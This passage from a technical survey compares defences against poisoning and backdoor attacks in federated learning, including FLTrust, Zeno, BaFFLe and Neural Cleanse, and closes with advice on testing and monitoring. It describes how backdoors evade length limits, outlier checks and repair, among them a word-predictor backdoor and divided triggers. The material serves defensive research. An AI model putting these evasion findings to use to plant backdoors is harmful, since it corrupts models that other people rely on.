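| Moderate trigger, four malicious clients | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Strong trigger | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Strong trigger, second dataset | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

On the main dataset, neither method meaningfully reduced the strong backdoor. In the same runs, FLTrust did protect ordinary accuracy, which was 91.1%, compared with 73.9% under FedAvg. Scoring updates against clean data can therefore protect ordinary accuracy without removing the backdoor.

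FLTrust's results look better on the second dataset, but part of the improvement may not come from removing the backdoor. About 96% of that traffic is harmless. The undefended model's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy over the ten classes, was 0.15, barely above the 0.10 it would get for labelling everything harmless. It probably labelled most attack traffic harmless with or without the trigger, and each such mistake counts as a success for the attacker. A better classifier lowers the attacker's success rate even if it does nothing about the backdoor.

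On a third dataset the effect was reversed, and the backdoor success rate rose from 0.33 without a defence to close to 1.0 with one. Tusar and Sazid attribute the low undefended rate to a poor model, not to robustness.

These experiments were short, with five training rounds in the strong-trigger test and three in the standard test with a moderate trigger. Results also varied widely between runs. In one ablation, RepGuard's success rate of 0.49 had a standard deviation of 0.28. The individual differences between FLTrust and RepGuard are therefore uncertain, but both failed under strong triggers by more than a few points.

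The attack success rate against FLTrust was 0.03 in the original experiments and 0.93 here. Differences in the attacks, the data and the length of training are a likelier explanation for this gap than the one Tusar and Sazid give. They argue that earlier methods of this type kept attack success rates near zero because those methods used knowledge of the attacker's trigger. That may be true of some filters, but FLTrust uses no such knowledge.

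### Validation on many clients' data

A server can look for rare inputs on clients' devices, where they occur. *BaFFLe* does this by having randomly chosen clients test each new model on their own data and vote on it. Ten validators with 600 images each would together hold 6,000 images, which would almost certainly include some examples of a type of input that makes up 0.1% of the data.

Validator voting can accept a backdoored model that harms only a few honest clients. Rare inputs often belong to a few people, such as patients with the same uncommon disease. If one validator holds all the affected images, it may be the only one with a reason to reject the model. To stop three malicious validators among ten from blocking good models, the server must require at least four votes to reject, so the other validators would overrule the one that noticed the harm.

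Honest clients with unusual data can also weaken the backdoor by training. In the example with two parameters, the honest client with unusual data sends an update of −1.2 in the hidden parameter, which cancels the malicious client's 1.2 when both have the same trust score. In all five of their tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor weakened as honest clients held more of the rare inputs with correct labels. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of them.

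Neither effect helps against an artificial trigger, because no honest client has examples of it. Validators could still notice side effects on ordinary inputs, but these can be as small as they were in the doodle experiment.

### Limits on size and checks for outliers

Another response is to combine the scores with rules that don't depend on clean data, such as a limit on the length of each update. *SABRE-FL* (2025) describes a version in which the server sets the limit from the median of the clients' updates. Wang and colleagues report that *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that limiting length and adding a little noise largely stopped backdoors that work by replacing the shared model. They then got past both measures with updates that stayed within the limit. FLTrust already limits length by rescaling updates, so adding another limit would help little.

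Stronger noise can remove a backdoor but also harms the model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* tested noise and limits on update length in a word-prediction task with 1,000 clients per round. The backdoor still worked when at least 5% of clients were malicious, and the settings that stopped it greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. A tight length limit alone stopped some backdoors, because the malicious updates for five of the ten target sentences exceeded it. When clients added noise during training, Tusar and Sazid found less harm to the model but also less protection against the backdoor. Their strongest privacy setting lowered the backdoor's success rate from 0.90 to 0.73.

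Outlier detection can also reject honest clients, because those with rare data are outliers too. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest photographs to ten honest clients, and Krum never chose their updates. Multi-Krum chose some of them, but only when several of these clients took part in the same round. In another test, one honest client held 588 photographs of planes from a different airline. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, and the shared model did badly on the client's photographs. Without a defence, the model learned from both the honest client and the attacker.

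This leaves a server with conflicting demands, because outlier checks remove the unusual updates that the methods in the section on clients with unlike data keep in the average. FLAME is meant to balance these demands by combining several mild measures, which *SABRE-FL* describes as clustering, length limits and noise. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that such defences usually slow training but significantly reduce the success of backdoors.

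Adding the server's own update to the average may work better if the server has enough data. When Tusar and Sazid removed the server update from RepGuard's average, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Cao and colleagues found that including the server update in FLTrust made the model more vulnerable, but their server had 100 examples and Tusar and Sazid's had over ten times as many. Tusar and Sazid's newer result is tentative because their runs varied widely.

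### Checking the finished model

The server can also use its clean data to look for a backdoor after training, without needing to know which client planted it. Wang and colleagues mention pruning defences, which remove the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may depend on those parts. These defences need clean data that represent all the clients, which a federated server may not have.

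Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network gives the correct answer on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. They also construct an example in which the backdoor occupies such a tiny part of the input space that a gradient-guided search would almost certainly miss it. These are worst-case results, and a particular backdoor may be much easier to find.

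Neural Cleanse checks an image classifier for backdoors by searching for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer to almost any image. The server can then retrain the model to ignore that pattern. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* points out that this method works only for pixel patterns and for models with a limited number of classes. It therefore can't find a backdoor triggered by a natural feature, such as an airline's colours, or a backdoor in a word predictor.

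Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors that several clients planted together, as part of *SoK*, a review with 875 training runs of its own. In some runs every malicious client taught the model the complete pattern, and in others each taught it a different piece. Neural Cleanse's repair weakened both kinds of backdoor, but one version of the divided backdoor kept 23.0 points more attack success than the complete one, a gap that appeared in every repetition. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the full pattern, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete pattern. A server that tests a repaired model only with the full pattern could therefore miss triggers that still work. These results cover only pixel patterns in image classification with plain averaging.

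The server can check more directly if it can guess what an attacker wants. Tusar and Sazid measured how much a correct guess helps by giving RepGuard the exact trigger, so that it could lower the score of any client whose model responded to it. The attack's success rate fell from 0.49 to 0.12. They treat this as an upper bound on the benefit, because a real server wouldn't know the trigger.

Guessing the backdoor inputs is more realistic when they are natural. The developer of a driving model can expect an attacker to target stop signs, so they can add unusual stop signs to the root dataset. In the example with two parameters, suppose these additions change the server update from (2, 0) to (2, −0.5). The malicious client's trust score then falls from 0.8 to 0.63, while the score of the honest client with unusual data rises from 0.8 to 0.92. The malicious client keeps most of its influence,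 and the added examples do nothing against a backdoor on inputs that the developer didn't think of.

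## Choosing a method and testing it before use

No score catches every attack, so the right method depends on how updates reach the server, how good the server's data are and what kind of damage matters most. FLTrust is the best starting point for a server that receives updates in rounds and holds a small, representative root dataset.

### Which score fits which conditions

A server that applies each update as it arrives has to judge updates one at a time, so the choice is between Zeno++ and AFLGuard. They performed about equally well with representative server data, but AFLGuard performed far better when half of the server's examples came from one class, so it is the safer choice if the server's data may be skewed. Zeno++ also rejected about half of the honest gradients in its original experiments.

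Among methods for updates that arrive in rounds, Zeno, ERR and LFR require the operator to know how many clients are malicious. Even an operator who knows that number has little reason to choose them, because in the worst case LFR with the exact number did barely better than the median, which uses no server data. FLTrust doesn't require the number, and it lost little accuracy in its original tests with 20% malicious clients.

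A server with thousands of clean examples can also use the losses to decide how many clients to keep, as FedGreed and loss-based clustering do. Clustering withstood attacks by half of the clients, but only in a test where the clients had similar data. FedGreed failed in one test where the clients' data was strongly skewed.

The root dataset sets the next limit. FLTrust tolerated root data in which one class made up 40% of the examples, but often failed under attack at 60%. An operator who suspects that much skew should improve the data first. If that is impossible, the alternatives have less evidence behind them:

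- BANT worked with heart recordings from outside the hospitals, but only in its developers' own test with five clients.
- FoggyTrust suits clients that fall into known groups, provided that the operator can collect a root dataset for each group.
- A rule that uses no server data avoids a misleading reference. For servers without root data, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

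FLTrust has worked best against attacks on overall accuracy. It also stops backdoors that depend on enlarged updates, but it may only slow other backdoors. An operator who mainly fears backdoors can still start with FLTrust, but should add correctly labelled examples of likely targets to the root dataset and check the finished model for backdoors separately.

### What each method costs the server

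The table gives the server's work per round, or per 100 updates for Zeno++, when 100 clients report in each round and the server has 100 clean examples. This assumes that FLTrust trains for one step on 32 examples and that Zeno++ computes a new gradient on 128 examples after every ten updates.

| Method | Models evaluated | Examples processed | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERR or LFR | 101 | 10,100 | 101 aggregations |
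| Zeno | 101 | 10,100 | Sorting 100 scores |
| FedGreed | 101 to 199 | 10,100 to 19,900 | Up to 99 averages |
| Zeno++ | None | 1,280, in training steps | 100 inner products |
| FLTrust | None | 32, in a training step | 100 inner products |

ERR and Zeno process the same number of examples, but ERR also repeats the aggregation for each client it leaves out. Zeno's original experiments used four examples per round instead of 100, which would reduce its total to 404 but make the scores noisier.

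FLTrust's inner products take about a fiftieth of the multiplications that Zeno needs to evaluate its models, even if the server also computes every update's length. An inner product takes one multiplication per parameter, while running a typical network on one example uses nearly every parameter at least once. The gap is wider for image networks, which reuse the same parameters at many positions in the picture.

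FLTrust also needs less memory. Its score for one client doesn't depend on the other clients, so the server can add each weighted update to a running total and then delete it. ERR, Zeno and FedGreed have to keep all the updates until scoring is finished. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, 100 updates take up 400 GB.

The overhead of scoring matters little for small models. In the doodle experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, FLTrust added less than a second to a 50-round run. Overhead becomes a serious obstacle when the server has to compute the scores without seeing the updates.

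### Scoring updates that the server cannot see

Many federated systems hide individual updates from the server because those updates can reveal private data. In secure aggregation, clients add random masks that cancel in the sum. If two clients have updates of 3 and 5, they can agree on the number 7, which one adds and the other subtracts, and send 10 and −2. The server learns that the sum is 8 but not either client's original update. Zeno, ERR, LFR, Zeno++ and FLTrust all need individual updates, so none of them works with secure aggregation without modification.

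BaFFLe avoids the problem because its validators test only the combined model. A server could also apply secure aggregation within groups of clients and score each group's sum, but one malicious client in a group corrupts that sum. With 20 malicious clients among 100 and random groups of ten, only about one group in ten would have no malicious clients.

Servers can also score updates that stay hidden by using multiparty computation, in which several computers each hold a meaningless piece of the data and calculate the result together. In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, Mia and Amini (2025) measured the time and communication this takes for a small network that recognises traffic lights. With the fastest of four protocols, 50 rounds of FLTrust took 13.99 hours (about 17 minutes per round), compared with 4.05 hours (about five minutes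 per round) for FedAvg under the same protection. FLTrust also needed about 14 times as many communications. The experiments ran on a machine with 16 GB of memory, so larger servers would be faster, but the ratios show how much the scoring adds.

Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, reduce the cost by scoring a compressed copy of each update. Their system has two servers:

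1. Each client hides its update behind a random mask.
2. A random matrix shrinks the updates to far fewer numbers while roughly preserving the distances and angles between them.
3. The second server, which holds the root dataset, works with the first to compute each client's cosine similarity and length. It learns nothing else about the update.
4. The first server combines the full-length masked updates, using the weights from the second.

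The slow encrypted operations involve only the masks, so the system can do them in advance. Compression reduced the computation 25- to 35-fold and communication 17-fold compared with the same system without compression. These figures don't measure how much more computation and communication the system needs than ordinary FLTrust.

Compression adds error to the scores. The strongest setting keeps one number in 10,000, which would leave 166 for the first section's classifier with 1,663,370 parameters. The error in a cosine similarity near zero would then be about 0.08, so an update of pure noise, which would normally score about 0.001 at most, could score 0.08 or more. Qin and colleagues report that the defence still worked at this setting, and that it withstood up to 40% malicious clients. Privacy depends on the two servers not pooling the information they hold, so different organisations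 would have to run them.

In *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), the clients compute the scores together on secret pieces of each other's updates. This calculation can add and multiply but can't directly set negative scores to zero, so a polynomial replaces that step. A nonzero polynomial can't equal zero for every negative similarity, so some updates that FLTrust would ignore get positive or negative weight. Cao and colleagues found that keeping negative scores at full strength made FLTrust ineffective against attacks, so an operator should check the polynomial's values between −1 and 0.

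A client can also score its own model and prove that it did the calculation correctly. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) proposes this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the server verify a statement without seeing the data behind it. The score is the cosine similarity between the client's whole model and a benchmark model. As the section on backdoors explained, comparing whole models is a weaker test than comparing updates. Clients also need the benchmark model to compute the score, so attackers would know the reference that FLTrust keeps secret.

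### Comparisons by other research teams

The developers of a defence usually choose the attacks and settings used to test it, so comparisons by other teams are valuable. Mouri and colleagues, who were promoting an attack and had no defence of their own to favour, compared FedAvg and nine defences in eight settings with 20% malicious clients. No attack reduced FLTrust's accuracy by more than 12.3 percentage points in any setting. Multi-Krum lost up to 22.6 points, and every other method lost more than 50 in at least one setting.

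Mouri and colleagues conclude that FLTrust is the most consistent defence, even with 30% malicious clients. In one setting, where the server selected 500 of 50,000 clients per round, FLTrust lost at most 6.9 points. But none of the attacks targeted FLTrust, while one was tailored to Krum and the trimmed mean. The ranking therefore shows how FLTrust handles general attacks, and an attacker who knows the server uses it might do more damage.

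Wu and colleagues, who developed FedGraM, got a much less favourable result. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients and moderately skewed data. In all but the last column, 50 clients took part in every round. In the last column, the server selected 50 of 500 clients per round, and the model was smaller. The LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks keep malicious updates close to honest ones.

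| Attack | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | ERR | FLTrust | FLTrust, 50 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE | 79.23 | 74.60 | 77.75 | 77.42 | 39.42 |
| Designed against trimmed mean | 58.44 | 74.26 | 80.42 | 74.93 | 37.04 |
| Min-Max | 65.59 | 75.29 | 49.52 | 78.30 | 19.06 |
| Min-Sum | 15.70 | 73.35 | 23.45 | 16.63 | 36.86 |

With 50 regular clients, FLTrust withstood every attack except Min-Sum, which the trimmed mean easily withstood without server data. ERR failed under both Min-Max and Min-Sum. When the server selected 50 of 500 clients, FLTrust did worse than FedAvg under three of the four attacks. It also reached 34.72% when malicious clients merely flipped labels, compared with 71.29% for FedAvg.

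Wu and colleagues suggest that the server's model drifts away from the clients' models because the server trains in every round while each client trains only occasionally. That would be a problem if the server kept training the same copy, but in FLTrust as Cao and colleagues define it, the server starts each round from the current shared model, as the selected clients do. The poor results may therefore come partly from a different implementation, especially since Mouri and colleagues found no such weakness with 500 of 50,000 clients. Given the poor results, an operator still can't assume FLTrust will work when few clients take part in each round.

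Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher case in *FedIDM*, with half of the participating clients malicious in half of the rounds. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error was 34% to 37% under two attacks and 76% under the third. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean had errors of at least 74% under all three attacks, and FedIDM's error was about 14%. On a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, FLTrust's error was 36% to 40%, and FedIDM's was about 16%.

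FedIDM gets its reference data from the clients. Each client condenses its dataset into a few synthetic examples and sends them to the server, which corrects suspicious labels and trains on the result. In tests, the server corrected between 71% and 97% of flipped labels. Yang and colleagues attribute FLTrust's errors to root data that differ from the clients' data. Matching the reference data to the clients' data may explain much of FedIDM's lead, but it requires clients to release synthetic data made from their private examples.

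Mia and Amini also compared 14 aggregation rules, with five malicious clients among 20. FLTrust's accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 98.7% under seven attacks, but plain averaging reached at least 97.9% under six of them. The exception was the enlarged backdoor updates, which reduced plain averaging's accuracy to 51.3%. Because most of the attacks failed even without a defence, this task provides little evidence about which defence is best.

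These four comparisons cover classifiers, not language model fine-tuning. The closest evidence for fine-tuning comes from Perifanis and Pavlidis, whose clients trained only 1.3% of an image model's parameters. Anyone scoring updates to a language model should treat the method's behaviour as unknown until they have tested it.

### Testing the defence before use

An operator can run the tests in simulation, with data divided among the clients about as unevenly as in the real system. Naturally divided data, if available, are better than an artificial split. The test examples must not appear in the root dataset or in any earlier training. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that 79.8% of the images in their evaluation set had also been in the central training set. They could still compare methods, but the accuracy figures were not a fair estimate of performance on new drawings.

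The full procedure has seven parts:

1. Train a model on the root dataset alone. If the defended model does no better, the clients contribute nothing useful and the operator doesn't need them.
2. Run FedAvg and the defence without attackers. The difference in accuracy is the price of the defence when nothing is wrong. Record the attacker's success measure here as well, since it is rarely zero. Perifanis and Pavlidis's model already classified 0.60% of circles as donuts before any client was malicious.
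3. In the same run, record how often the defence rejects honest clients, separately for each group, such as a region, device type or main class. If five of 100 clients hold all the data on one disease and the defence always rejects them, the overall false positive rate is only 5%. For FLTrust, also compare each group's share of the total weight with its share under FedAvg.
4. Skew the root dataset deliberately. Raise the share of one class in steps, repeat this with a class that the model finds hard, and then remove a class completely. Attack the model at each step, because a skewed root dataset usually weakens protection before it reduces accuracy.
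5. Raise the share of malicious clients from zero to well beyond the expected level, and vary which clients are malicious, because the data they hold can matter more than their number.
6. Test an attacker who knows the scoring rule. Give it access to the honest updates and the server update, and let the malicious clients cooperate. Real attackers will know less, so this estimates the damage under pessimistic assumptions. Include backdoors whose updates have ordinary lengths, which the original FLTrust tests left out.
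7. Measure attack success separately from accuracy, on inputs that don't already belong to the attacker's chosen class. Also measure accuracy for each class. When three clients in the doodle experiment made FedAvg misclassify 12.6% of circles, overall accuracy fell by only 1.1 points.

Each test should run several times with different random splits, since a gap of a point or two can be due to chance. Each run should last as long as real training, or at least until the attack success rate stops rising.

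The operator should decide what counts as failure before seeing any results. For example, a hospital network might reject any defence that excludes one hospital in more than a tenth of the rounds, even if its average accuracy is excellent.

### Warning signs in operation

The run without attackers also provides normal values for later monitoring. In each round, the server should log the length of its own update, every client's score and the number of rejected updates, and compare them with those values.

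A group of clients whose trust scores stay at zero is a serious warning sign. If the clients share a region, language or device type and have scored zero since they joined, the root dataset probably lacks examples like theirs. The operator should collect some and check whether the scores rise. If unrelated clients' scores suddenly drop from normal to zero together, an attack or a faulty software update is more likely. The server can leave those clients out while the operator investigates, but banning them permanently based on scores alone could exclude honest clients.

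When the server update shrinks, training may be almost finished, in which case the clients' updates shrink too. If the clients' updates stay long, the model has probably learned the root examples too well, and FLTrust's rescaling then slows training unnecessarily. Replacing the root examples with ones the model has not trained on fixes this. With Zeno++, the operator should also check that the tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero, so that the test doesn't become more lenient as the server update shrinks.

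If every client scores zero in the same round, the server should keep the current model by default. Perifanis and Pavlidis programmed their server to apply its own update instead, which is less safe for the reasons given in the section on FLTrust. After several such rounds, the operator should pause training and check the root dataset for wrong labels or tampering.

A general fall in honest clients' trust scores is easy to miss, because the server can lose much of its protection before accuracy changes. The scores may fall because the clients' data have changed since the operator collected the root dataset, for example when phone keyboard users adopt new slang. Collecting fresh examples is again the first thing to try.

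Zeno rejects the same number of updates, $b$, every round, so its rejection count is uninformative. The server should instead count how many of the updates it keeps have negative scores. If most rounds have at least one, $b$ is probably too low or the evaluation sample too small.

If accuracy on one class drops suddenly, the operator should return to an earlier version of the model. Perifanis and Pavlidis recommend that production systems monitor every round, authenticate clients and keep the ability to roll back. Because a backdoor can grow slowly, the saved versions should go back much further than the last few rounds. Before resuming training, the operator should find out which clients' updates gained weight during the rolled-back rounds.
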